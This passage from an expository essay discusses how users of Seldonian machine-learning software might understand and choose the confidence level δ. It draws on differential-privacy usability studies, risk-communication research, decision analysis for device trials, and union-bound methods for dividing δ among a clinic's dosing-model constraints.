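The test had limits that matter for δ. The risk rose only from 50 to 52 per cent, so participants had only a small increase to understand. The four statements compared the risk with that of sharing unprotected data and of sharing nothing, and covered two general principles of the method. None tested whether participants knew what the 26 out of 50 counted, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one sample sentence they are cases in which data might leak, in another they are participants whom someone identifies,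 and in the notices they are statistics that reveal a visit. A reader could reasonably take the sentence about participants to mean that half the app's customers will be exposed. The same mistake would lead a reader to think that a δ of 0.05 means one patient in twenty will be harmed.

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) uses an explanation whose logic is much closer to that of δ. In its example, an employee wants to say in a company survey that their manager does not support them. The manager knows that everyone else will answer favourably, and will see only a noisy count of the unfavourable answers. The researchers told participants that the company would generate many potential reports and send the manager just one. For ε = 0.5, they said that 39 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe the employee had answered unfavourably if the employee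 did not take part, and 61 out of 100 if the employee did.

The 61 comes from a short calculation. The manager's best rule is to suspect the employee whenever the noisy count is above one half. If the true count is 1, the noise leaves it above one half with probability

1 − ½ e^(−ε/2),

which is 0.61 at ε = 0.5 and 0.93 at ε = 4. Readers don't need any of this. They need only accept that the report is one draw from many possible ones, as the clinic's data set is.

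The 963 respondents saw either these pairs of frequencies, the same pairs with a grid of icons, five sample reports for each choice, or one of two comparison texts. They answered two true-or-false questions. The easier one asked whether the manager was more likely to suspect an employee who gave the unfavourable answer, and the harder one asked whether the manager was more than twice as likely to. People who saw the frequencies, with or without icons, understood the risk better than people who saw sample reports. They were also more likely to feel that they had enough information than people who read an earlier description that left ε out. But none of the explanations meaningfully improved people's feeling that they understood the protection.

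In three studies, how informed people felt did not match how informed they were, though the mismatch took a different form in each. A designer who chooses an explanation of δ by asking users whether it is clear could easily choose the wrong one.

*Usable Differential Privacy* (Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) reports a usability study in which 20 people with data analysis experience used PSI, a tool for publishing private statistics. Participants had to enter ε and a second parameter, also called δ, which is roughly the probability of a blatant privacy violation. Nearly all entered values in line with the tool's recommendations. The researchers later told them that the data were more sensitive than they had thought and asked them to adjust the tool accordingly. Four of the 20 failed because they tried to increase privacy through another control, such as the confidence level or the error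 estimates.

PSI calls α the "confidence level", but α is an upper bound on the probability that the true error exceeds the displayed error, so a smaller value means more confidence. The Seldonian toolkit reverses the term in the same way. When the researchers asked for 98 per cent confidence, two of the 20 participants could not set it.

Murtagh and colleagues suggest that people may be able to use a privacy tool well without fully understanding it, as they do with most software. In their study, eleven participants voiced confusion about the privacy budget, the total amount of privacy loss that the tool divides among the statistics, but still completed an average of 8.9 of the 11 tasks. This is reasonable evidence about operating a tool, but the tasks specified what to achieve, and the recommendations supplied sensible starting values. A doctor setting δ must also decide what to aim for,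 and using the software successfully doesn't show that the chosen value matches that aim.

Experts have difficulty too. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 specialists about what a label for differential privacy should disclose. The specialists agreed that it should include ε, the privacy δ, and the unit of privacy, which is whatever the guarantee protects as one item, such as a person or a single record. They agreed less about the normal range of values for some of the parameters. The paper also describes a data release that explained its unit so confusingly that researchers in the field thought the guarantee was weaker than it was, and the explanation had to be clarified. The Seldonian δ also has a unit in this sense, one run of the algorithm on a fresh data set, which could be stated on the screen that asks for δ.

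The label is for technical readers, and how to inform lay readers remains an open problem. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) says researchers still need to develop ways of selecting privacy parameters that non-experts can easily understand.

### Percentages, frequencies, odds and samples

δ does have one advantage over ε, which is that it is already a probability. At ε = 4, the formula that Franzen and colleagues used gives a risk of 98 per cent, and the one behind the employee's reports gives 93. Both are correct, because the first describes the most revealing output possible and the second an average over outputs. A δ of 0.05 is 5 per cent whoever does the converting, so the choice of format is mostly a choice of how to say it.

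Percentages are familiar, and medical reviews that Franzen and colleagues summarise recommend them for comparing several options. One of those reviews advises caution with percentages below 1 per cent, but a careful user may well want a δ that small. Hoag and colleagues' sample constraint uses δ = 0.001. If a doctor wants a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, correctly converts it to 0.1 per cent and then types 0.1, they have set δ to 10 per cent, a hundred times the chance they intended.

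Stating δ as a simple frequency, such as 5 out of 100, has the practical advantage that the writer has to decide whether the 5 are patients, models or runs, which a percentage does not require. The medical advice is to keep the denominator small and the same throughout, to prefer multiples of ten, and to avoid a numerator of 1, which distorts people's sense of the risk. People also sometimes judge 1 out of 10 to be less likely than 10 out of 100. These recommendations conflict for δ. To show 0.05 and 0.001 side by side with the same denominator and no numerator of 1, the clinic would need something like 100 out of 2,000 and 2 out of 2,000, and that denominator is no longer small.

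Natural frequencies divide the count twice. In the table of 1,000 runs in the discussion of returned models, for example, 55 runs return a model, and 45 of those models are unsafe. Franzen and colleagues left this format out because their privacy risk did not need it, but *To share or not to share* (2023), which asked laypeople what privacy risks they would accept, used it. It seems the most promising format for δ, because the mistake about returned models comes from losing track of the total number of runs, and natural frequencies state that total. However, the clinic cannot fill in the whole table beforehand. It knows the ceiling of 50 unsafe models in 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05, but it would have to estimate how many runs return a model.

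Nanayakkara and colleagues call their explanations with pairs of frequencies "odds". These differ from betting odds, which would express a δ of 0.05 as 1 to 19. Franzen and colleagues left out betting odds because there was too little research on them.

Sample outcomes worked badly for ε and would work worse for δ. If the true failure rate is 0.05, a user shown five sample runs would see no failure 77 per cent of the time. At 0.001, this rises to 99.5 per cent. A grid of 100 icons with five in another colour would show 0.05 well enough, but showing 0.001 would take 1,000 icons, with one in another colour.

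Another common recommendation is to give both sides of a risk, for example that 5 per cent of patients have side effects and 95 per cent do not. If 5 clinics in 100 get an unsafe model, the other 95 include any that get no model, so a designer could mislead readers by writing that 95 get a safe one.

No format removes the effect of numeracy. Nanayakkara and colleagues included the icon grids partly because earlier research had found that they sometimes help people with weaker number skills. The overconfidence that Franzen and colleagues found is harder to fix with a picture, because overconfident people do not know that they need help. Some researchers test participants' understanding first. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) required participants to read a tutorial and pass a quiz before choosing a value of ε, so its results describe people who had already shown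 some understanding. A quiz could also work at the clinic, where the software could accept a δ only after the user had answered a question or two about it.

### A statement for the clinic

For constraint 1 at δ₁ = 0.05, a plain statement might read:

> Imagine 100 clinics with the same kinds of patients as ours. Each collects its own 2,000 records and runs this program once. On average, at most 5 of the 100 clinics will receive a new dosing model that makes low blood sugar more common than our present model does. The others will receive a new model that does not, or will keep the present one. If only 6 clinics receive a new model, as many as 5 of those 6 could have a bad one. These are counts of clinics, so they do not show how many patients will have low blood sugar or how much more common it could become.

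If the clinic uses the t bound, "at most 5" should be "at most about 5". The wording is untested. A test could use one false item for each of the four misreadings:

| Misreading of δ | False item | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's chance of harm | At most 5 in 100 of our patients will have low blood sugar because of the new model. | The numbers count clinics |
| The chance that the model now in use is unsafe | We have received a new model, so the chance that it is a bad one is at most 5 in 100. | The example of 6 clinics |
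| The amount of harm allowed | The new model can make low blood sugar at most 5 per cent more common. | The last sentence |
| The share of returned models that are unsafe | Of the clinics that receive a new model, at most 5 in 100 receive a bad one. | The example of 6 clinics |

The correct answer to every one of these items is "false", so a questionnaire with only these items would repeat the fault that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found. It also needs true items, such as "Some of the 100 clinics may receive no new model", and an "I don't know" option like the one Nanayakkara and colleagues offered.

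The statement should work best at preventing the first and third misreadings, which it directly contradicts. The second is the hardest to prevent, because the 5 in 100 does apply before the run, and only the example of the 6 clinics hints at why it stops applying once the run has produced a model. Many readers will probably still apply the 5 per cent to that model, as many seem to do with confidence intervals.

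The statement is also more than 100 words long, far longer than "δ = 0.05", and a busy doctor may skip it. The software could at least generate the statement's third sentence from the value the user types. Someone who typed 0.95 by mistake would then read that up to 95 of the 100 clinics will receive a model that makes low blood sugar more common. Murtagh and colleagues added a similar safeguard to PSI, which now warns people who enter unusual or unsafe values.

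## How a person could choose the level

A doctor who understands the statement about 100 clinics still has to decide whether up to 5 bad models in 100 is acceptable. This can't be decided mathematically, because the guarantee is equally valid at 0.05 and 0.001. The doctor could use a conventional value, choose an acceptable risk directly, or state how bad each kind of mistake would be and calculate the level from that.

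### Adopting a convention

The obvious choice is 0.05, which many users will remember from a statistics course. A shared value saves effort, makes guarantees comparable between clinics, and makes it harder for someone to pick a level just because it lets a favoured model pass.

The conventional level differs between papers on medical devices. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) give 2.5 per cent as the usual limit on false positives in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues (2025) give the usual one-sided limit as 5 per cent in a study of devices for Parkinson's disease. The safety test is also one-sided, because it checks only whether g could be above zero. A clinic that enters 0.05 because "medicine uses 5 per cent"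 may therefore be allowing twice the error rate of many device trials. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues call the 2.5 per cent figure purely arbitrary and mostly historical, and object that it ignores how severe the disease is.

The Seldonian examples do not provide a default either. Their values of δ range from 0.001 to 0.1, so two newcomers who copied different examples could end up with guarantees that differ in strictness by a factor of 100.

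When a field has no agreed way to set a parameter, researchers can choose very different values, as they have in privacy research. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, found that researchers had evaluated their algorithms with values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining why. An ε of 0.01 lets one person's data raise the probability of any result by about 1 per cent, while an ε of 7 lets it raise that probability by a factor of nearly 1,100. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people who had used the method and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε, or even on how to approach the question.

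*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) surveys 140 commercial and governmental uses of differential privacy and compares them with academic work. The median ε was 0.1 in academic papers, 2.7 in companies, and 5.8 in governments and non-profit bodies. Some organisations chose ε arbitrarily, while others followed common practice, adjusted it until the results were useful enough, or met a regulator's requirement. Academic researchers had something like a convention, typically a value below 1, but organisations that needed accurate results from real data did not follow it.

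Khavkin and Toch hope their list will give practitioners a baseline. It would at least show newcomers when a value is unusual, but a typical value is no better justified than the choices behind it. The values also refer to different things, since the survey lists ε per day for systems that analyse data continually but per release for single releases such as a census. A borrowed δ has the same problem, because a value that suits a model learned once may not suit one that the clinic relearns every month.

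### Naming an acceptable risk

Because δ is a probability, a user could decide what chance of failure is tolerable and enter it directly. People can make this kind of judgment, but their answers vary greatly.

*Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson’s disease understanding patient preferences* asked 38 people with Parkinson's disease and 49 with multiple system atrophy, a related degenerative disease, what risk of sudden death they would accept for a chance of a cure. The median answer was 0.055 per cent for Parkinson's and 1 per cent for multiple system atrophy. The middle half of the Parkinson's answers ran from 0.001 to 5 per cent, a five-thousandfold range. The researchers had expected the patients with multiple system atrophy to accept more risk because their quality of life was so poor, but many would not accept any added risk of death.

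These patients were deciding about their own bodies and were offered a cure. A doctor setting δ decides for a whole clinic and must consider the chance of receiving a bad model, which is further from daily experience than the chance of dying. There is little reason to expect doctors' answers to agree more closely than the patients' did.

The risk people will accept also depends on what they get in return. In *To share or not to share*, 311 participants imagined being asked for their data. One group was asked for medical records to help improve treatment, and the other for a month of chat messages to help build a free language-learning app. Each person answered "share" or "don't share" 225 times as the risk varied, stated as 1 case of misuse in some number of cases. The researchers calculated the ε at which half of the answers would be refusals. It was 1.12 overall, 2.09 for the medical records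 and 0.17 for the messages.

The researchers concluded that people regard their messages as more sensitive than their medical records, contrary to earlier findings. But participants may also have accepted more risk for medical research because they valued it more than a language app, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The threshold also rose from essentially zero with 1,000 contributors to 4.54 with ten million, because one person is harder to pick out of a larger crowd, so the same ε corresponds to a smaller stated risk.

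The participants lost nothing by saying no. With 10,000 contributors, the threshold was an ε of 0.31, which would most likely produce a useless system, according to *To share or not to share*. Similarly, a doctor asked only what chance of a bad model is acceptable, and not told that a stricter level makes a solution harder to find, could answer "one in a million" and then receive No Solution Found every time.

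*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* tested how people choose ε when they have more information. The 56 participants who passed its quiz all had degrees and a background in computing or mathematics. They chose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for each of two questions about a data set on people's incomes. They had to protect the people in the data while keeping the answers as accurate as possible. All participants saw how much the published answers could vary at each ε, and a treatment group of 27 also saw a chart of how the risk of disclosure varied among the people in the data.

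For both questions, 19 of the 27 people with the chart chose 1.5 or 2, while the choices of the 29 people without it varied much more. Prior knowledge of differential privacy made little difference. The researchers conclude that the chart helped people choose, but agreement doesn't show that they chose well. The gap between the most and least exposed people was much narrower at 1.5 and 2 than at higher values, so participants may have settled where the chart began to look alarming. A chart drawn on another scale might have led them to agree just as strongly on another value. Still, the experiment supports showing users what they gain and lose at each level before they choose. For δ, that would mean listing next to each value the chance that a safe candidate passes.

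Users could also name a risk they care about and leave the conversion to software. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, derive results that make this possible for ε. Suppose an observer starts out believing with probability p that a person's record is in the data. After seeing a result published under ε, with the privacy δ at zero, the observer's belief can be at most

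p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

Someone who expects the observer to start at 50 per cent, and will tolerate at most 60 per cent afterwards, needs ε = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A clinic could choose δ in a similar way. Its staff may care most about what share of the models that clinics receive are unsafe. That share is at most δ divided by the share of runs that return a model. If the staff will accept 2 per cent and expect half of all runs to return a model, they need a δ of 0.01. They may have to repeat the calculation a few times, because a smaller δ makes the algorithm return models less often, which raises the upper bound again.

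People seem to find it much easier to name a tolerance. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) had 18 people with no training in AI assess the fairness of a model that rates applicants for credit. In sessions of about 95 minutes, with a purpose-built tool and a researcher to help, the participants turned their own ideas of fairness into 47 measurable criteria. All 18 set thresholds for how much unfairness they would accept, mostly between 0 and 20 per cent. Two set different thresholds for different situations instead of a single cut-off.

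The participants also went beyond the rules that experts usually supply. Of the 15 criteria that applied a standard fairness measure unchanged, 13 concerned features that the law does not protect, such as whether the applicant had an unskilled job. This is encouraging for the Seldonian plan to have users write g. But the thresholds are tolerances, and participants did not have to say how sure they wanted to be that the model met them. That would have required a second, less familiar number for each criterion.

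### Weighing the two mistakes

The safety test can go wrong by passing an unsafe candidate or by rejecting a safe one. Lowering δ makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. If the user can say how bad each mistake would be, the best level is the one with the lowest expected cost:

Expected cost = π·δ·H + (1 − π)·(1 − power)·M.

Here π is the chance that the candidate is unsafe, H is the harm from returning an unsafe model, and M is the loss from missing a good one. Power is the chance that a safe candidate passes. H and M can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

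Suppose the clinic sets π to 0.3 and M to 5. For a candidate whose true g₁ is three standard errors below zero, the power is about 0.91 at δ = 0.05, 0.75 at δ = 0.01 and 0.46 at δ = 0.001. With the clinic's 1,600 safety records, three standard errors corresponds to preventing about 2.4 lows per 100 days.

| δ | Power | Cost of missed models | Total cost if H = 100 | Total cost if H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
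| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 1.82 | **0.62** |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.88 | **1.18** | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.90 |

If an unsafe model would cause a harm of 100, the best of these levels is 0.01. Tightening it to 0.001 would reduce expected harm by 0.27 but add about 1.02 in losses from missed models. If an unsafe model would cause a harm of only 20, the best level is 0.05.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a level to the judgement it implies about the two errors. With these values of π and power, 0.05 is the best of the three levels only if returning an unsafe model is less than about 9 times as bad as missing a good one. The strictest level, 0.001, is best only if returning an unsafe model is more than about 75 times as bad. A clinic that uses 0.05 by habit is acting as if it had made the first judgement, and its staff might disagree with that judgement if they saw it written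 down.

The formula assumes that an unsafe candidate passes with probability exactly δ, which is true only of borderline candidates. If every unsafe candidate added one low per 100 days, and so passed only about 0.2 per cent of the time at δ = 0.05, the expected cost at that level would fall from 1.82 to 0.37, and 0.05 would be the best of the three levels even with H at 100. The candidates most likely to pass are also the least harmful, so using a single value of H overstates the danger further. A fuller calculation would average over all the candidates the algorithm might select, using each one's harm and chance of passing.

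For these reasons, the simple rule tends to recommend too strict a level. It can recommend too lenient a level if the statistical assumptions fail and unsafe candidates pass more often than δ allows.

A more basic objection is that the user now has to supply three numbers, π, H and M, instead of one unfamiliar number, δ. Thomas and colleagues designed their framework so that users would not have to choose the penalty weight λ, but the ratio of H to M looks rather like another weight. A user who cannot choose δ may find it just as hard to say whether a bad dosing model is 10 or 50 times as bad as a missed improvement.

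The objection is serious, but rough estimates can be enough. In the example with H at 100, δ = 0.01 remains the best of the three levels for any π between about 0.17 and 0.62. With π at 0.3, it remains the best for any H between about 47 and 376. The user therefore needs only the right order of magnitude. A bad estimate also does less damage than a badly chosen λ. If the clinic misjudges H, it gets a level that is too strict or too loose, but the guarantee at that level still holds, whereas a badly chosen λ may leave the user with no assurance at all.

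The user does not need to supply every value. The designer can estimate power from the amount of data and its variation, and could roughly estimate π by simulating how often candidate selection picks an unsafe model. A doctor is better placed to judge H and M, which describe harm. M should include the harm that patients continue to suffer under the current dosing model, so a clinic whose current model works badly should give M a high value.

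### Levels derived from patients' preferences

Medical researchers have already used this approach, under the name Bayesian decision analysis, to set error rates for trials of devices. The heart-failure study by Chaudhuri and colleagues minimises

p₀·α·L₁ + p₁·β·L₂,

which is the same formula in other symbols. The chance that the device does not work is p₀, and p₁ is the chance that it does. The false-positive rate α takes the place of δ, and β is the chance that the trial misses a device that works. L₁ and L₂ are the losses to a patient from the two mistakes.

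The patients compared hypothetical devices that differed in survival, physical ability, deaths and complications. The researchers worked out from these choices how much weight the patients gave to each, so the patients never had to put a number on L₁ or L₂. The false positive was a device with no benefit that raised deaths within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and complications by 10 points. The false negative meant missing a device that carried the same risks but also gave an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. By the patients' weights, the false positive was 3.52 times as bad as the false negative.

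The researchers set both p₀ and p₁ to 50 per cent, reasoning that a trial makes sense only when experts are uncertain. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best α was 3.2 per cent, with a power of 83.2 per cent. On the study's figures, keeping α at the usual 2.5 per cent would raise the expected loss by only about 1.4 per cent.

Other assumptions changed the answer much more. When the researchers reduced the assumed added complications from 10 points to 5, the best α rose to 7.7 per cent, and at 12.5 points it fell to 1.3 per cent. The ratio of the losses is sensitive to this assumption because a riskier device is worse if it fails and less of a loss if patients never get it. A clinic would face similar sensitivity with a dosing model that only slightly improves on the present one, because M would be close to zero and small errors in estimating it would greatly change the recommended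 δ.

The results also depended on patients' tolerance for risk. For the more risk-tolerant group, many of whom already had a heart device, the best α was 9.4 per cent. The risk-averse group would have been better off without the device even if it worked, so the method recommended rejecting it for them without a trial.

The Parkinson's study by Chaudhuri and colleagues found a similar division. The best levels ran from 4.0 to 10.0 per cent for patients who had already received deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, and from 0.2 to 4.4 per cent for those who had never had it. In both groups, the level rose with the severity of the symptoms. The usual 5 per cent would therefore be too lax for every group of patients new to the treatment and too strict for many of the others.

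The preferences came from a survey of 2,740 patients, reported in *Parkinson's Patients' Tolerance for Risk and Willingness to Wait for Potential Benefits* (Hauber, Mange and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked patients for the highest risk of depression or anxiety, a brain bleed or death that they would accept in exchange for a stated benefit, such as less pain or better movement. Patients accepted more risk for larger benefits, and far more risk of depression or anxiety than of a bleed or death, which suggests that they understood the questions. But they all came from an online study, 94.6 per cent were White and 69.8 per cent had a four-year degree, so a level calculated from their answers may not suit other patients.

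Rincon-Gonzalez, Selig and colleagues (2022) report in *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* that manufacturers and trial designers have made limited use of the method, partly because good data on preferences are scarce. They stress that a survey should cover the people who will use the device. A manufacturer might be able to pay for such a survey, but a single clinic with 2,000 records probably could not, and would have to use results from patients elsewhere.

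The clinic might still be able to do a small version of this by asking its patients to choose between pairs of dosing models, for example one that causes an extra low every 100 days but prevents three highs, and one that changes nothing. Their choices would show how many highs they consider as bad as one low, and the staff could use that ratio to estimate H and M. Patients would compare outcomes they have experienced, while the software handled the probabilities.

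### When the user is not the one at risk

The professional who sets δ is often making a decision about other people. For example, a hiring manager might set it for a rule that protects applicants.

In the expected-cost formula, the applicants bear most of H when the algorithm returns a discriminatory model, and the employer bears most of M when a useful model fails the test. Suppose the employer puts H at 20, the applicants would put it at 100, and they agree on everything else in the earlier example. The employer will choose 0.05, although 0.01 would be best on the applicants' figures. The employer can make this choice in good faith, because 0.05 is the best level for the costs it bears.

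Leaving the choice entirely to the applicants would not work well either. An applicant who gains nothing from a new model has an M of zero, so the best δ is also zero, and the algorithm would never return a model. That would hurt the applicants if the employer's present method is unfair. The conflict is milder at the clinic, because patients are harmed by an unsafe model but also benefit from a better one, though the doctor may still weigh the two differently than the patients do.

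Hsu and colleagues address the same conflict for ε by considering both the participant and the analyst. Suppose a person who stays out of a study has an expected cost E from harmful events, such as an insurer learning that they smoke. Taking part raises that cost by at most (e^ε − 1)E, and a rational person will ask for at least that much in payment. If E is £50, the payment is about £5 at ε = 0.1 and £86 at ε = 1. The analyst needs an ε large enough for accurate results but small enough to keep payments within a limited budget. Sometimes no value meets both requirements.

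The people at risk could set an upper limit on δ, and the user could work out the smallest δ at which the run is still worth doing. If that smallest δ is above the limit, the clinic needs more data before it runs the algorithm. Hsu and colleagues assume that people can estimate E, which may be as hard as estimating H. They also point out that deciding which harms a study is responsible for is not purely technical, and suggest that the law might settle it.

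Public bodies choose such numbers for people who never agreed to take part. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) observes that the loudest critics accepted trading some accuracy for privacy but objected to how much accuracy the Bureau gave up. Few people could join that argument because, although the trade-off is easy to explain, the meaning of 19.61 is not. Judson and Feigenbaum also argue that parameters like this turn questions of social choice into technical settings that the lawyers and officials who govern them cannot easily interpret. A δ of 0.05 in hiring software is another such parameter, and it may attract less attention because it looks like ordinary statistics.

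Dwork and colleagues see the need to choose ε as an opportunity, because it forces an institution to decide how much privacy to give up and to write the decision down. They propose a public register in which organisations would disclose their values of ε and related practices, so that outsiders could compare them. Six years later, Khavkin and Toch still found too little disclosure in industry. Different readers would need different information. Kazan and colleagues distinguish a layperson deciding whether to take part, a regulator checking that an organisation has dealt with the risks, and the person who has to select the value. An entry for the clinic's δ could give the estimates of π, H and M as well as the result. A patient who has no view on whether δ should be 0.01 may well have one on whether a bad dosing model is only 20 times as bad as a missed improvement.

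In their heart-failure study, Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that advisory panels that include patient groups could help regulators set the losses. A panel at the clinic could do the same for H and M, and leave π and power to the designer. The panel would still have to settle disagreements among patients. The clinic runs the algorithm once for everyone, so if its patients differ as much as the Parkinson's patients did, no single δ will suit them all. The clinic could choose the level that suits most patients and let the more cautious ones stay on the present dosing model.

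## Separate and joint guarantees, and dividing delta between constraints

The clinic has three constraints and enters a δ for each. Setting all three values to 0.05 does not by itself guarantee at most a 5 per cent chance of receiving a model that breaks one or more of the rules, though the staff may conclude that it does.

### Each constraint, or all of them together

A separate guarantee covers one constraint at its own confidence level. The Seldonian problem requires one for each constraint: Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

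A joint guarantee puts all the constraints inside one probability:

Pr(g₁(a(D)) ≤ 0 and … and gₙ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Thomas and colleagues point out in the supplement to their 2019 paper that "for every i" is outside the probability, so each constraint must hold "independently" at its own level. They use "independently" to mean one at a time and do not assume that violations are statistically independent.

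A joint guarantee implies separate ones at the same level, because any model that violates constraint 1 violates at least one constraint. The reverse does not hold. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C* uses the line-fitting problem described earlier, with δ = 0.1 for each of two limits on the error, a minimum of 1.25 and a maximum of 2.0. Together, these guarantees give only 80 per cent confidence that the error lies between the limits, though a reader could easily assume 90. The error cannot be above 2.0 and below 1.25 at once, so no run breaks both limits. If each limit were broken in 10 per cent of runs, both separate guarantees would hold, but the error would fall outside the range in 20 per cent of runs.

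Thomas and colleagues note that a user who wants two constraints to hold together can encode them as a single constraint. The natural way is to take the largest of the constraint functions,

g(θ) = max(g₁(θ), g₂(θ), g₃(θ)),

which is zero or less exactly when all three are. One δ then covers everything. An overview of this kind of problem, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), describes a similar conversion and warns that it can destroy convenient structure in the original constraints and make the problem harder to solve.

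Hoag and colleagues' constraint editor includes a max() function, so a user could in principle type such a constraint. The software would then need an upper confidence bound for it. If it computed that bound from intervals, as it does for constraint 3, all the intervals would have to hold simultaneously, as UMass explains. The software would therefore still have to divide δ among them, without the user seeing it. It already does this within constraint 3, which needs an upper and a lower limit for each of the two error rates. If δ₃ is 0.02, an equal division gives each of the four limits 0.005.

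### The union bound

What can a user conclude from separate guarantees alone? For each run of the algorithm, let Vᵢ be 1 if the returned model violates constraint i, and 0 if it does not or if the answer is No Solution Found. Then V₁ + … + Vₙ is the number of constraints violated in that run. Whenever there is at least one violation, this number is at least 1, so the share of runs with a violation cannot exceed the average number of violations per run:

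Pr(at least one violation) ≤ E[V₁ + … + Vₙ] = Pr(V₁ = 1) + … + Pr(Vₙ = 1) ≤ δ₁ + … + δₙ.

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality or the Bonferroni inequality. The middle step holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, regardless of how the quantities are related. The bound therefore holds whether or not violations tend to occur together.

With ten constraints at δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.50. The true figure depends on how the violations overlap. If each one occurs in exactly 5 per cent of runs, three cases are easy to calculate:

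| How the ten violations occur | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 0.50 |
| Independently (1 − 0.95¹⁰) | 0.40 |
| Always in the same run | 0.05 |

The sum counts a run that violates four constraints four times, though it is only one bad run. Dependence lowers the true figure when it makes violations coincide, but can raise it above 0.40 when violating one constraint makes violating the others less likely. A user who assumes independence and reports 0.40 may therefore understate the risk, whereas 0.50 is always safe to report.

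It may also be far too high, because real violations can be much rarer than δ allows. If an algorithm returns a candidate only when it passes every test, the joint guarantee can be stronger than the sum implies. But someone who knows only the ten separate guarantees cannot rule out a 0.50 chance of violating at least one constraint.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore argue in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) that the sum is usually close to the true chance of at least one violation in their field, vehicle route planning, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another. The gap also shrinks quickly as the total gets smaller. If ten independent violations share a total of 1 per cent equally, the chance of at least one is about 0.996 per cent. The bound is loosest when all N constraints fail together, in which case the true chance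 is only 1/N of the total.

Constraints on a learned model may overlap more than obstacles do. Thomas and colleagues tried five definitions of fairness on students' grades, but Seldonian Toolkit explains that they applied each one independently, at δ = 0.05. Requiring one model to satisfy all five would give a union bound of 0.25. One of the five limits the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates to 0.2, another does the same for false-positive rates, and a third limits the sum of the two gaps to 0.35. A model that breaks the first two limits has gaps adding up to more than 0.4, so it must also break the third, and the union bound counts that model three times. At the clinic, constraints 1 and 2 probably overlap less, because a model that recommends too much insulin causes more lows but fewer highs.

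### Equal shares

A user who wants a joint guarantee can apply the union bound in reverse, by fixing the total δ and choosing values of δᵢ that add up to it. The simplest choice is δ/n for each of n constraints. With a total of 0.05, each of the clinic's three constraints gets about 0.0167, and each of ten constraints would get 0.005. Even if the clinic knew that violations were independent, it could raise each of its three shares only to 0.0170.

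Proofs in safe learning rely on this division. An algorithm there has to try options while still learning which ones are safe, as when a physician tests therapies whose effects are unknown. In *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019) want all m constraints to hold at all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, so they give each constraint at each step a share of δ/(Tm). With δ = 0.05, 100 steps and 5 constraints, each share is 0.0001. Shares this small are practical because the confidence regions widen only slowly as the shares shrink.

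*Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) also guarantees that every step satisfies all the constraints with probability at least 1 − δ, using a method that needs fewer measurements when there are many variables. Both papers use one δ for the whole process, so a user of either method would not have to know how many constraints there are or what share of δ each one gets.

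### Unequal shares

The union bound does not require the shares to be equal. Ono and colleagues explain the advantage of unequal shares with the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but saves no time on a straight. A good driver therefore stays well away from the wall on the straights and takes most of the 0.1 per cent risk at the corner.

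Optimisation researchers call this risk allocation. They apply it to chance constraints, which require a plan to meet a condition with at least a stated probability. They divide the risk using the same arithmetic, but as Thomas and colleagues note, most of their methods need to know the probability distribution of future conditions, while a Seldonian algorithm does not.

*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calls equal division simple but generally conservative, meaning stricter than necessary. In its route-planning problem, some constraints have no effect on a given route, so the planner can give them a share of zero. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) study controllers that replan at every moment. They point out that a division fixed in advance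 is often conservative because the best division may change as the system moves. Their method chooses the shares together with the control actions, which makes the optimisation harder, so they have to approximate part of it. Equal division is still common. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026), for example, uses it in one of the standard methods it compares with its own.

For the clinic, a constraint deserves a larger share if it is hard to confirm, and a smaller share if violating it would do serious harm. Suppose a candidate meets all three constraints. Its true g₁ and g₂ lie five standard errors below zero, which for low blood sugar means about 3.9 fewer lows per 100 days. Its true g₃ lies only three standard errors below zero. If constraint 3 is treated as a single test like the others, the chances that this good candidate fails are:

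| Constraint | Equal share | Chance of failing | Unequal share | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low blood sugar | 0.0167 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| 2. High blood sugar | 0.0167 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 3. Error gap | 0.0167 | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.106 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 0.128 |

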